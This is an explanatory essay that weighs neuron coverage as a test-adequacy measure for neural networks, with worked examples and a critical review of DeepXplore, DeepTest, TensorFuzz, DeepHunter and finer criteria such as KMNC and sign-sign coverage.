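# Whether high neuron coverage shows that a neural network has been tested enough

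## Neural networks, test suites and how neuron coverage is computed

Neuron coverage measures how much of a neural network a set of test inputs exercises. It is the share of neurons whose output rises above a chosen threshold for at least one of those inputs. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) introduced it as a counterpart of code coverage, which measures how much of an ordinary program its tests have run. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 89 papers, identifies it as the first coverage criterion for neural networks.

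Neural networks steer cars and help diagnose patients, but nobody can test them on every possible input. Testers have to decide when to stop, and neuron coverage is one possible basis for that decision.

### Neurons, layers and classifiers

A neural network is a long calculation made of small units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the outputs of earlier neurons by numbers called weights, adds the results together with a constant called the bias, and applies a simple function to the sum. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) gives the neuron's output as $\sigma(\sum_i w_i N_i + b)$, where the $N_i$ are the earlier outputs, the $w_i$ are the weights, $b$ is the bias and $\sigma$ is the function. This function is often ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves a positive sum unchanged and turns a negative one into 0.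 A ReLU neuron with a negative sum therefore contributes nothing to the neurons after it, which is the simplest sense in which a neuron can be "off".

Neurons are arranged in layers. The input layer holds the raw input, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image. One or more hidden layers follow, and the output layer gives the result. A classifier, a network that sorts inputs into categories, has one output neuron per category, so a classifier of handwritten digits has ten. Its answer is the category whose neuron has the largest output. Training, rather than a programmer, sets the weights, adjusting them over many labelled examples until the network's answers mostly match the labels.

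### Test suites, oracles and statement coverage

A test suite is the set of inputs on which someone tests a program or a network. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), a literature review, lists four parts of a test: the input, the program, the output, and the oracle, which decides whether the output is right. Suppose a function for recognising leap years receives 1900 and returns "false". To judge that output, the oracle needs a source for the rule that century years are leap years only if they are divisible by 400. A function written without this rule would give the wrong output for 1900, 2100 and 2200. Each wrong output is a failure, and the missing rule that causes all three is a fault.

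*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, points out that without an automatic oracle, a person has to judge each output. This takes a lot of work for neural networks, which are trained for tasks such as recognising pedestrians because nobody could write down the rule. Researchers often use substitutes. *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) gives two common ones: counting an altered input as a failure if the network's answer differs from its answer on the original, or running two networks on the same input and counting a disagreement as a failure. Neither method checks whether the answers are correct. The first records a failure even when the alteration corrects a wrong answer, and the second misses any mistake that both networks make in the same way.

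Code coverage addresses a separate matter, which is how much of the program the tests have reached. Its simplest form is statement coverage, the share of a program's statements that run at least once during testing. The logic is easy to accept in one direction: tests that never run a line cannot reveal a fault in it. Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001), in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, a NASA guide to a stricter criterion for aviation software, show how little follows in the other direction. Their example has two steps:

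- if x > 1 and y = 0, replace z by z / x;
- if z = 2 or y > 1, add 1 to z.

The single input x = 2, y = 0, z = 4 executes every statement, so statement coverage is 100%. The first condition holds, so z becomes 2; then the second holds, and z becomes 3. If the programmer had typed "or" instead of "and" in the first condition, the same input would still give 3 and the test would pass. An input with y = 1 would expose the error, because the correct program leaves z at 4 and the faulty one changes it to 3. Hayhurst and colleagues call statement coverage a minimal requirement at best.

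Statement coverage is a test adequacy criterion, a rule for judging whether a test suite is thorough enough or how close it comes. It is a structural criterion because it refers to the program's internal parts. It works badly for neural networks because a network's code does much the same arithmetic whatever the input. Pei and colleagues needed only ten randomly picked inputs to run every line of code for each network they tried. Inputs differ in the numbers they produce in the neurons, so Pei and colleagues measured coverage by counting neurons instead of lines of code.

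### The definition, with its threshold and its scaling

Let $N$ be the set of all neurons in the network, $T$ the test suite, $out(n,x)$ the output of neuron $n$ on input $x$, and $t$ the activation threshold. Neuron coverage is

$$NC(T) = \frac{|\{\,n \in N : out(n,x) > t \text{ for some } x \in T\,\}|}{|N|}.$$

The formula printed in *DeepXplore* mistakenly has "for all $x$" where this one has "for some $x$". In their experiments, Pei and colleagues count a neuron as covered if its output exceeds the threshold "for at least one input", and Usman and colleagues define the measure in the same way. Under the printed formula, adding a test could lower coverage but never raise it, the reverse of how a measure of thoroughness should behave. *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (2025) still has the "for all" version. *Fuzzing the brain* (2025), which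 concerns the testing of networks that control neurostimulation, uses another variant, counting outputs "greater than or equal to" $t$. This changes almost nothing at most thresholds, but for ReLU neurons at $t = 0$ it would give 100% coverage on any input, since their output is never negative.

A coverage figure means little without its threshold, because the same tests can give very different coverage at different thresholds. Guo and colleagues give 0.5 and 0.75 as typical values, and 0 is also common. Usman and colleagues ran the 10,000 images in the standard test set of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, through a small classifier called LeNet-1. Coverage was 100% at $t = 0$, 61.9% at 0.2, 30.95% at 0.5 and 23.81% at 0.75. With ResNet20, a larger network for colour photographs, coverage was still 99.16% at a threshold of 0.5 but dropped to 13.99% at 0.75.

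Neuron coverage also depends on what counts as a neuron. Image networks commonly apply one small filter at every position of the picture, which produces a grid of values called a feature map. MindSpore's *Source code for mindarmour.fuzz_testing.model_coverage_metrics*, from a published testing library, averages each grid into a single number and treats that as one neuron. MathWorks' *Neuron Coverage for Deep Learning Networks* (2022) also averages over the picture, then compares the absolute value with the threshold. A filter that responds strongly in only one corner may therefore count as inactive. The total number of neurons used to calculate coverage also varies, even for the same network. Pei and colleagues list 52 neurons for LeNet-1, while the percentages that Usman and colleagues report for it fit a total of 42, which would be the network without its ten final outputs.

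Then there is scaling. Different layers can produce numbers of quite different sizes, so that one threshold would be trivial for one layer and out of reach for another. Where this happens, Pei and colleagues first rescale the outputs of each layer to the range from 0 to 1, by

$$\frac{out - \min(out)}{\max(out) - \min(out)},$$

where the minimum and the maximum run over the neurons of that layer for that one input. The most active neuron in a layer always gets 1 and the least active always gets 0, however strong or weak the layer's response was as a whole (provided the outputs are not all equal).

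### A network of six neurons

Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, use a toy network small enough to work through by hand. It takes two numbers, $a$ and $b$, and has two hidden layers of three ReLU neurons each, with all biases at zero. Call the neurons A1, A2, A3 in the first hidden layer and B1, B2, B3 in the second. The sums in the first layer are

- A1: $4a + b$
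- A2: $-2b$
- A3: $-a + b$

and those in the second, with the letters now standing for the outputs after ReLU, are

- B1: $2A_1 - 7A_2 + A_3$
- B2: $3A_1 + 6A_2 - 5A_3$
- B3: $-A_1 + 4A_2 + 9A_3$

For the input (0, 1), the first-layer sums are 1, −2 and 1, which ReLU turns into 1, 0 and 1. The second-layer sums are then 3, −2 and 8, and the outputs are 3, 0 and 8. At $t = 0$, four of the six neurons are on. For the input (0, −1), the first-layer outputs are 0, 2 and 0, and the second-layer outputs are 0, 12 and 8, so three neurons are on.

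| Input | A1 | A2 | A3 | B1 | B2 | B3 | Neurons on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 8 | 4 of 6 at t = 0 |
| (0, −1) | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 8 | 3 of 6 at t = 0 |
| (0, 1), scaled | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.375 | 0 | 1 | 3 of 6 at t = 0.75 |
| (0, −1), scaled | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.67 | 2 of 6 at t = 0.75 |

Each of the six neurons is on for at least one of the two inputs, so the pair's coverage is 6/6, or 100%. (The "for all" formula would give 1/6, because only B3 is on for both inputs.) Coverage is now saturated, meaning that no further test can raise it. With scaling and a threshold of 0.75, the pair covers five neurons, because B1 reaches only 0.375.

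Scaling can turn the same output into different values. B3 outputs 8 for both inputs. On (0, 1), that is the largest output in the layer, so it becomes 1. On (0, −1), B2 outputs 12, so B3's 8 becomes 0.67. At a threshold of 0.75, B3 counts as on for the first input and off for the second. *DeepGauge* (2018), which proposes finer criteria, makes the general objection that the same scaled value means different things for different inputs, and that scaling removes differences in strength between them. In the toy network, (0, 0.001) produces outputs a thousand times weaker than (0, 1) does, but the two sets of outputs are identical after scaling. *DeepGauge* also objects to a single threshold for all neurons, since a neuron whose output is always small may never cross it.

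The larger worry is that a suite can reach full coverage while missing most combinations of active neurons. Each of the six neurons can be on or off, which makes at most $2^6 = 64$ activation patterns. With these weights, only twelve can occur, leaving aside inputs that put some sum at exactly zero. The two test inputs reach full coverage but produce only two of those twelve. The input (1, 2) gives outputs of 6, 0, 1 and then 13, 13, 3, a pattern with five neurons on that neither test produced, and adding it to the suite leaves coverage at 100%.

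Patterns matter because a ReLU network follows a different formula in each region of its inputs. Near (0, 1), where A1 and A3 are on, the output of B1 is $7a + 3b$. Near (3, −1), where A1 and A2 are on, it is $8a + 16b$. After the input (0, 1), neuron coverage counts B1 as covered, although no test has used the second formula. A network with 52 neurons has at most $2^{52}$ patterns, about 4.5 quadrillion, but it is harder to work out how many of them a trained network can produce.

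The coverage calculation did not use the oracle. Sun and colleagues give no weights between the second hidden layer and the output in this example, so the network does not yet have an answer that could be right or wrong, but coverage of its hidden neurons is still 100%.

### Adversarial examples

Much of the evidence about neuron coverage involves adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that the network gets them wrong. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reproduces the best-known picture of one, in which a change too faint to notice turns a network's answer from "panda" to "gibbon". A natural input is of the kind that the network receives in use, and was not produced by an attack or a test generator.

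The usual way to make an adversarial example uses the gradient. Training uses a loss, a number that grows as the network's answer moves away from the correct label. The gradient shows which direction of small change to each pixel would raise that loss. The method in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) changes every pixel once, by the same tiny amount $\epsilon$, in the direction that raises the loss. One network in that paper misclassified 89.4% of the resulting images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. The 89.4% is an attack success rate, the share of deliberately altered inputs that a network gets wrong.

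Projected gradient descent, or PGD, which *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) credits to Madry and colleagues and describes as arguably the most widely used attack of its type, replaces the single step with many smaller ones. It typically starts from a random point within the permitted distance $\epsilon$ of the original image. In the notation of *On the Robustness of Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2024), each step is

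$$x^{k+1} = \Pi\left(x^{k} + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(x^{k}, y)\right)\right),$$

where $y$ is the correct label, $L$ the loss and $\alpha$ the size of the step. The operation $\Pi$ is the projection: it pulls any pixel that has strayed further than $\epsilon$ from its original value back to the limit. Recomputing the gradient after every step lets the attack follow the network's bends, which a single long step would overshoot.

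Such attacks appeal to testers because they provide a test oracle with almost no extra work. If the change to an input is too small for a person to see, the correct label cannot have changed, so a different answer is a failure. The same gradients can also be used for coverage-guided test generation, in which a program alters an existing input (the seed) to raise coverage. Pei and colleagues did this by increasing the output of a neuron that was still inactive. An attack and a coverage-guided generator may therefore use mostly the same methods, but they have different goals, and an input that activates a new neuron will not necessarily reveal a new mistake.

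Testers still lack an agreed rule for when to stop testing a machine learning system. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) lists defining completeness and reliable end-of-test criteria among the major limitations of traditional testing when applied to machine learning. Structural coverage is one of the proposed stopping rules. Neuron coverage is the simplest of these proposals. It takes little compute and is easy to report as a single percentage.

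## The case for neuron coverage as a measure and a guide

The argument for neuron coverage starts from the fact that a network's logic lies in its learned weights rather than its code. Pei and colleagues argue that each neuron tends to pick out its own feature of the input, such as an edge, a nose or a headlight, largely independently of the others. The lower a neuron's output, the less it influences the neurons after it. If one neuron responds to fog and no test image contains fog, the neuron stays inactive and the rules that depend on it play no part in any answer the testers check. On this view, those rules are untested, just like a line of code that never runs during a program's tests.

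Huang, Kroening and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*, describe the expectation that a network with high coverage is less likely to contain undetected bugs, because high coverage suggests that testers have exercised more of its behaviour. Guo and colleagues find the same assumption behind tools that generate tests to raise coverage.

Pei and colleagues illustrate the danger of low coverage with an imaginary network that tells cars from faces. One of its neurons responds to noses and another to the colour red. A photograph of a clown with a red nose activates both, and the network answers "car". Ordinary testing will probably miss this mistake, because few test photographs show a red nose. Pei and colleagues compare the mistake to a software bug that appears only when the input is one particular 32-bit number. The example shows why rare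 inputs matter, but full neuron coverage would not require a photograph of the clown, because an ordinary face and a red car would cover both neurons.

The case against code coverage is simpler, because the ten random inputs that ran every line of code covered at most 33.1% of the neurons in any network at a threshold of 0.75, and only 0.3% in one large image classifier. Neuron coverage also keeps rising long after code coverage has stopped. All 10,000 MNIST test images together covered between 57.7% and 83.6% of the neurons in three digit classifiers. Neuron coverage can therefore distinguish a small test suite from a large one even when both run every line of code. But the difference may have nothing to do with mistakes, since many quantities grow with the size of a suite, including the number of distinct pixel values in it.

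In a second experiment, Pei and colleagues ran 100 pairs of MNIST images showing the same digit and 100 pairs showing different digits through LeNet-5, a classifier with 268 neurons. Each image activated about 84 neurons. Images of the same digit shared 74.2 of these on average, and images of different digits shared 45.9. Activation thus follows something the network uses to tell digits apart, and a test suite that leaves out a digit will tend to have lower coverage. But coverage increases little with variety within a class. Two images of the same digit cover about 94 neurons, only ten more than a single image, whereas two images of different digits cover about 121. Yet many failures occur on unusual examples of a familiar class, such as a badly written 4.

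### How DeepXplore generates tests

DeepXplore, the tool that Pei and colleagues built around neuron coverage, needs no labels for its test inputs, because it counts a disagreement between several networks trained for the same task as a failure. Software engineers call this differential testing, and have long used it on compilers and other programs that exist in several versions. The tool works as follows:

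1. Take a seed input that all the networks put in the same class, and pick one of the networks at random.
2. Pick a neuron that no test has yet switched on.
3. Compute how a small change to each part of the input would affect a combined objective, which rewards both disagreement and a higher output from the inactive neuron.
4. Adjust the change to fit the constraints for that kind of input, and alter the input by one step.
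5. If the chosen network now disagrees with the others, save the input and record which neurons it switched on. Otherwise, go back to step 2.

DeepXplore then moves to the next seed, and stops when it reaches the coverage the tester asked for. The objective is

$$\sum_{k \neq j} F_k(x)[c] - \lambda_1 F_j(x)[c] + \lambda_2 f_n(x).$$

Here $c$ is the class that the networks all assigned to the seed, $F_k(x)[c]$ is the probability that network $k$ gives to that class, $j$ is the network chosen to give a different answer, and $f_n(x)$ is the output of the inactive neuron. The first two terms keep the other networks' predictions at $c$ while moving network $j$'s prediction away from it. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the balance between the terms.

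Suppose three networks each give a seed image a probability of 0.95 of being a 7, $\lambda_1 = 1$, $\lambda_2 = 0.1$, and the chosen neuron outputs 0. The objective is 0.95 + 0.95 − 0.95 = 0.95. If a change to the image lowers the probability to 0.90 in two networks and 0.20 in the third, and raises the neuron's output to 2, the objective rises to 0.90 + 0.90 − 0.20 + 0.2 = 1.80. DeepXplore follows the objective's gradient towards such inputs, a method called gradient ascent.

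The coverage term gives the search no direction when a ReLU neuron has a negative sum, because a tiny change to the input leaves the neuron switched off and its gradient is zero. The term can help when a neuron is weakly active but still below the threshold, a case that arises only if the threshold is above zero.

DeepXplore saves an input to the suite only if the networks disagree on it, even if the input raises neuron coverage. Pei and colleagues chose this design deliberately. They write that high neuron coverage alone may not induce many erroneous behaviours, while a search for disagreements alone might keep finding the same underlying cause in different forms. They claim that pursuing both goals works better than pursuing either alone.

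The constraints in step 4 keep the inputs realistic. For images, Pei and colleagues used three kinds:

- a change in lighting, which raises or lowers every pixel by the same amount;
- a single small rectangle that covers part of the picture, as if something blocked the lens;
- many tiny black rectangles, which imitate dirt on the lens.

For Android apps, DeepXplore can add entries to the manifest (the file that declares an app's permissions and components) but cannot remove any, so that the app still works.

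Pei and colleagues tested fifteen networks in five groups of three, one group each for handwritten digits, photographs, driving, PDF malware and Android malware. With 2,000 seeds for each network, they found between 789 and 2,000 inputs that made the networks in a group disagree. One driving network correctly turned left on a road scene but turned right, towards the guardrail, when the picture was slightly darker. The method depends on the networks being different enough. With two versions of LeNet-1 whose training sets differed by one image, DeepXplore found no disagreement within 1,000 steps. When the sets differed by 10,000 images, it found one after 257 steps on average.

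### What the coverage term added

To test whether coverage improves the search, Pei and colleagues ran DeepXplore on 2,000 MNIST seeds without the coverage term ($\lambda_2 = 0$) and with it ($\lambda_2 = 1$), and did this three times. They measured diversity by L1 distance, the sum of absolute differences in pixel values between a generated image and its seed. They measured coverage at an activation threshold of 0.25.

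| Run | Coverage term | Average L1 distance | Neuron coverage | Disagreements found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | without | 237.9 | 69.4% | 871 |
| 1 | with | 283.3 | 70.6% | 776 |
| 2 | without | 194.6 | 66.7% | 789 |
| 2 | with | 253.2 | 67.8% | 680 |
| 3 | without | 170.8 | 68.9% | 734 |
| 3 | with | 182.7 | 70.2% | 658 |

The coverage term raised the average distance by 7% to 30%, although coverage itself rose by little more than one percentage point. It also lowered the number of disagreements by 10% to 14%. Pei and colleagues consider this a worthwhile trade-off because anyone can produce more disagreements by making tiny changes to an image that already causes one. They prefer fewer, more varied findings to many with the same cause.

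That preference is reasonable, but L1 distance is a weak sign of variety because it measures how far each image lies from its seed, not how much the generated images differ from one another. Ten copies of a digit, all brightened by the same large amount, would score high despite having no variety. Pei and colleagues applied only the lighting constraint in this experiment, so the images could change only in brightness, and a larger distance means a larger shift in brightness. The coverage term gave the search a second goal, which may just have made it change each image more before reaching a disagreement. Pei and colleagues did not group the disagreements by cause, which they would have needed to do to show that the extra distance uncovered different faults.

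DeepXplore raises neuron coverage. With the same number of inputs, equal to 1% of the original test set, it covered on average 34.4% more neurons than randomly chosen test inputs and 33.2% more than adversarial examples. It could reach 100% coverage when the fully connected layers were not counted. Ordinary test data and standard attacks evidently leave many neurons unused. But neither of the other two methods was designed to activate new neurons, so the comparison shows that DeepXplore's search achieves its own goal, but it doesn't show whether covering the extra neurons reveals mistakes.

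A more practical test is whether the generated inputs improve the network. Pei and colleagues added 100 of them to the 60,000 MNIST training images, labeled them by the networks' majority vote, and trained three classifiers for five more epochs (passes through the data). Accuracy improved by 1 to 3% more than it did with 100 random or adversarial images. The result is promising for so few images but hard to interpret. The classifiers started at 98.3% to 99.0% on the standard test images, so they could gain less than two points there, and Pei and colleagues do not say which images they used to measure the improvement. They also did not retrain with inputs generated without the coverage term, so the gain may come only from using inputs on which the networks disagree.

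The same doubt applies to their other use of DeepXplore. They relabelled 30% of the 9s in a training set as 1s, trained a network on the result, and generated images that a clean network read as 9 and the corrupted one read as 1. By looking for the training images most similar to these, they identified 95.6% of the mislabelled examples. The tool is good at finding where two networks differ, but the experiment does not isolate what neuron coverage contributed.

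### The mutation loop

Later tools borrowed a simpler procedure from fuzzing, which tests ordinary programs on large numbers of randomly altered inputs. Such a tool picks a seed from a pool of inputs, alters (or "mutates") it at random and runs the network on the result. It records any output that counts as a failure. If the new input raises coverage, the tool adds it to the pool, where it can later become a seed. The tool discards most other inputs and repeats the cycle until time runs out.

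Here the tool uses coverage to filter inputs, and it does not need gradients. The idea is that some failures lie many small changes away from any ordinary input, too far for a single random change to reach. An input that produces new activity inside the network may be a step towards such a failure, even if the network still answers correctly. The tool therefore keeps that input and changes it further instead of starting again. How well this works depends on whether new coverage corresponds to progress towards a failure.

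Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017), in *DeepTest*, used neuron coverage with a threshold of 0.2 to guide tests of three networks that steer a car, from a competition run by the online school Udacity. Their tool applies two random transformations to a road image, such as a rotation and a change in contrast. If coverage rises, the tool keeps the new image as a seed and tries the same transformations first in the next rounds. After a set number of failed attempts, it moves on to another image.

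There is no single correct steering angle for a road image, so Tian and colleagues allowed a margin. Fog, blur or a small rotation should hardly change how a car steers. An altered image passes if

$$(\hat{\theta}_i - \theta_{ti})^2 \le \lambda \, MSE_{orig},$$

where $\hat{\theta}_i$ is the human driver's angle for the original image, $\theta_{ti}$ is the network's angle for the altered one, and $MSE_{orig}$ is the network's mean squared error on the original images. With $\lambda = 5$, the squared error on an altered image may be up to five times the usual average before it counts as a failure.

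The guided search raised coverage efficiently. In one network, 100 seed images covered 46% of the neurons in the image-processing part. Applying seven transformations one at a time, at ten settings each, produced 7,000 images and raised coverage to 75%. The guided search reached 88% with 254 images. Some of that advantage may come from combining two transformations, since each unguided image used only one.

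The evidence from the failures is less clear. Tian and colleagues report 6,339 erroneous behaviours, but only 820 of them, or 13%, came from the guided search. Another 4,448 came from adding fog, 4,112 of these in a single network, 741 came from adding rain, and the remaining 330 came from single transformations. Tian and colleagues did not use coverage to choose the fog and rain images. The guided search may still have been productive for its size, since it generated only 1,339 images across the three networks in the coverage experiment. But they did not compare it with random pairs of transformations, and the guided images skipped a filter that single transformations had to pass. Checking the failures by eye, they judged 46 of the 820 to be false alarms, a higher rate than for fog or rain.

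Tian and colleagues also offer direct evidence that coverage reflects what a driving network does. For each image, they compared the share of active neurons with the steering angle. The rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, was 0.78 in one network but only −0.10 and −0.11 in the other two. All three correlations were statistically significant, and they conclude that coverage can approximate the diversity of a network's behaviour. However, the relationship was almost too weak to be useful in two of the three networks, and a correlation with steering angle does not show that coverage is related to steering errors.

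Odena and Goodfellow (2018), in *TensorFuzz*, kept the loop but rejected neuron coverage because, they argued, a few inputs can bring it to its maximum and it treats each neuron separately. Their tool, also called TensorFuzz, records the outputs of a set of neurons, often just the final layer or the one before it, as one list of numbers. An input counts as new coverage if the distance between its list and the most similar one recorded so far exceeds a chosen limit. This measure has no upper limit of 100%, and it can register a new combination of neurons even when each of them has been active before.

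Odena and Goodfellow's experiments give the clearest support for guided search because they compare it with random search. In the first, they trained a digit classifier with deliberately careless arithmetic that could produce "not a number", the value a computer returns for an undefined result. No image in MNIST triggered it. In all ten of its runs, TensorFuzz found an image that did, while random search found none in ten runs of 100,000 samples each. This kind of failure is also easy to recognise, since an undefined result is wrong whatever the correct label is.

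The second experiment compared a classifier with a copy that stored its numbers in 16 bits instead of 32, a common way to save memory. The two agreed on all 10,000 test images. With changes of at most 0.4 to any pixel, TensorFuzz found disagreements for about 70% of the seeds it tried, while random search with the same number of changes found no new ones. The third experiment ran each method for 24 hours on a small language model trained on Shakespeare. Both methods got the model to repeat itself, but TensorFuzz got it to produce six of ten forbidden words and random search only one. The networks were small and one of the faults was planted, but coverage of some kind clearly helped. These results support the loop and the distance measure, but they don't support counting neurons one by one.

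In *DeepHunter*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2018) compare neuron coverage directly with other measures. (They wrongly describe TensorFuzz's measure as basic neuron coverage.) Their tool alters images in batches, using eight transformations that include blur, noise, brightness and rotation. To keep the original label valid, it allows each image only one geometric change, such as a rotation or a shift. Other changes may alter a few pixels by any amount or many pixels slightly. The network classifies every seed image correctly, so a different answer on an altered version counts as a failure.

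Xie and colleagues ran the tool for 24 hours on each of seven networks, once with neuron coverage as the guide and once with each of five other structural criteria. Guided by neuron coverage, it raised that coverage from an average of 28.3% to 33.9% and found about 19,500 failures. With the other five criteria, it found between 34,600 and 54,200. The gap comes entirely from the four larger image classifiers, where neuron coverage led to only 5,000 failures and each of the other criteria led to more than 32,000. On the three small digit classifiers, neuron coverage led to 14,500, more than three of the other criteria did. Xie and colleagues did not run the tool without any guidance, so their figures do not show how much any of the criteria improves on chance.

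Neuron coverage did worst on ResNet-20, where it led to no failures. After 24 batches, with coverage at only 10.8%, no altered image switched on a new neuron, so the tool stopped adding images to its pool. Every image it tried from then on was a single change away from one already in the pool. Under the limits that Xie and colleagues set, one change was rarely enough to cause a mistake. They attributed the poor results to neuron coverage being too coarse, since an image that changes how strongly the neurons respond but switches on no new ones isn't kept for further changes.

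## The case for finer coverage criteria

By 2018, several groups of researchers held that coverage was the right idea but that neuron coverage was too crude a version of it. The trouble that Xie and colleagues had with ResNet-20 fits this view. These groups wanted to count something finer, so that a test suite would have more to cover and coverage would take longer to saturate. Researchers have tried counting levels of output within a single neuron, pairs and combinations of neurons, and the joint behaviour of a whole layer.

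### Levels and extremes of a single neuron

To apply the criteria in *DeepGauge*, the tester runs all the training inputs through the network and records the lowest and highest output of each neuron $n$, $low_n$ and $high_n$. Outputs between these limits form the neuron's "major function region", and outputs beyond them form its "corner-case region". Mistakes could occur in either region, so *DeepGauge* defines separate criteria for each.

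K-multisection neuron coverage (KMNC) deals with the range between the limits. It divides that range into $k$ equal sections, $S^n_1$ to $S^n_k$, and gives the share of all sections, across all neurons, that at least one test reaches:

$$KMNC(T,k) = \frac{\sum_{n \in N} |\{\,i : out(n,x) \in S^n_i \text{ for some } x \in T\,\}|}{k\,|N|}.$$

For the extremes, let $U$ be the set of neurons that some test pushes above $high_n$, and $L$ the set that some test pushes below $low_n$. Neuron boundary coverage (NBC) uses both sets, and strong neuron activation coverage (SNAC) uses only the upper one:

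$$NBC(T) = \frac{|U| + |L|}{2|N|}, \qquad SNAC(T) = \frac{|U|}{|N|}.$$

Top-k neuron coverage (TKNC) does without thresholds and compares neurons with one another. If $top_k(x,i)$ is the set of the $k$ neurons in layer $i$ with the largest outputs on input $x$, then

$$TKNC(T,k) = \frac{\left|\bigcup_{x \in T} \bigcup_i top_k(x,i)\right|}{|N|},$$

which is the share of neurons that have been among the $k$ most active in their layer at least once. A related figure, top-k neuron patterns, counts the different combinations of leading neurons that the suite produces across all the layers.

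Suppose a neuron's outputs on the training data ran from 0 to 10, and four tests give 1, 1.5, 9 and 12. Without scaling, the first test alone covers the neuron under plain neuron coverage with a threshold of 0.75. With $k = 5$, the tests cover two of the five sections, because 1 and 1.5 fall in the first and 9 falls in the last. The output of 12 is above the training range, so it counts towards NBC and SNAC. If this is a ReLU neuron, its output can't go below 0, so no test can cover the region below its training range.

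To test whether the criteria respond to mistakes, *DeepGauge* started with the 10,000 MNIST test images and added 10,000 adversarial versions of them, made with one of four attacks. The table gives the results of two of the attacks on LeNet-4, a digit classifier with 148 neurons. JSMA changes relatively few pixels to push the network towards a chosen wrong digit. The Carlini–Wagner attack looks for the smallest change that causes a mistake.

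| Criterion | Test images only | With JSMA images | With Carlini–Wagner images |
|---|---|---|---|
| KMNC, k = 10,000 | 39.7% | 52.3% | 50.1% |
| NBC | 9.1% | 16.2% | 10.5% |
| SNAC | 13.5% | 27.7% | 13.5% |
| TKNC, k = 1 | 62.2% | 66.2% | 64.9% |
| Top-1 patterns | 787 | 1,395 | 1,389 |

Plain neuron coverage barely changed under any of the attacks, at any of four thresholds. On 5,000 ImageNet photographs, coverage on the finer criteria rose again. One attack that takes many small steps raised SNAC in ResNet-50 from 4.7% to 13.1%. *DeepGauge* concludes that higher coverage on these criteria may mean a better chance of finding defects, but that a rise in coverage does not guarantee finding new ones.

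The experiment's weak point is that every adversarial set doubled the size of the suite, and no comparison added 10,000 more ordinary images. KMNC is especially sensitive to suite size. If a neuron's outputs fell uniformly at random across 10,000 sections, going from 10,000 to 20,000 inputs would raise its coverage from about 63% to about 86%. All four attacks raised LeNet-4's KMNC to between 49.7% and 52.3%, as one would expect if the number of images mattered more than how the attack changed them. SNAC rises only when outputs leave the training range, and adding the Carlini–Wagner images did not change it.

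Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021) made a better-controlled comparison in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*. They took 100 test images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, and made 10,000 copies with faint random noise added. They then measured how much these copies and the 10,000 real test images each added to the coverage that the training images had already reached. In a ResNet50 classifier, the real test images added 8.5 percentage points of KMNC at $k = 100$, while the noisy copies added 27.0.

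Yuan and colleagues also applied Carlini–Wagner changes to 1,000 test images and kept only those that didn't change the network's answers. These images raised NBC by 3.3 points in the same classifier, while the full set of 10,000 ordinary test images did not raise it. Changes made by PGD did not raise NBC either. The boundary criteria can therefore respond to unusual activity when the network is making no new mistakes, which makes the *DeepGauge* results weaker evidence about defects.

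### From aviation software to pairs of neurons

Another way to refine coverage is to look at how neurons affect each other. This approach follows modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which the NASA guide by Hayhurst and colleagues explains. A decision in a program, such as whether to enter a branch, often depends on several true-or-false conditions. MC/DC requires tests in which each condition, on its own, changes the outcome of the decision. The aviation software standard DO-178C requires MC/DC, as Sun, Huang and colleagues note in *Structural Test Coverage Criteria for Deep Neural Networks*.

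Their example is the decision "(a > 3 or b = 0) and c ≠ 4". Four tests are enough, out of eight possible combinations:

| Test | a > 3 | b = 0 | c ≠ 4 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | false | true | false | false |
| 2 | true | false | true | true |
| 3 | false | false | true | false |
| 4 | false | true | true | true |

Tests 2 and 3 differ only in the condition on a, and the decision changes with it. Tests 3 and 4 do the same for b, and tests 1 and 4 for c. Tests 1 and 2 alone would give every condition and the decision both truth values, but they change all three conditions together, so nobody could tell which one affected the decision.

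Sun and colleagues carry this over to networks by treating a neuron as a decision and the neurons in the layer before it as its conditions. The sign of a neuron's sum before ReLU takes the place of true and false. Under sign-sign coverage, or SS coverage, two inputs cover a pair of neurons, one in each of two neighbouring layers, if

- the sum of the earlier neuron changes sign between the two inputs;
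- no other neuron in that earlier layer changes sign;
- the sum of the later neuron changes sign.

SS coverage is the share of all such pairs that the suite covers. It matches MC/DC only approximately, because the other neurons in the earlier layer keep their signs but may change their values, and those changes alone can flip the later neuron. Sun and colleagues therefore add three criteria, in which a large change in value replaces the change of sign in the earlier neuron, the later one, or both.

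In the six-neuron network, SS coverage requires much more than neuron coverage. The inputs (0, 1) and (0, −1) give 100% neuron coverage, but they cover none of the nine pairs between the hidden layers because all three first-layer neurons change sign from one input to the other. If the tester adds (3, −1), the first-layer outputs go from 0, 2, 0 at (0, −1) to 11, 2, 0, so only A1 changes. B1's sum rises from −14 to 8 and B3's falls from 8 to −3, while B2's stays positive. The suite now covers two of the nine pairs, A1–B1 and A1–B3.

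With these weights, a suite needs at least eight inputs to cover all nine pairs (leaving aside sums of exactly zero). One such suite is (0, 1), (2, 3), (2, 1), (−1, 1), (−20, −1), (−2, −1), (0, −1) and (17, −8). These inputs produce eight of the network's twelve possible activation patterns, so a suite can achieve full SS coverage and still leave a third of the patterns untried.

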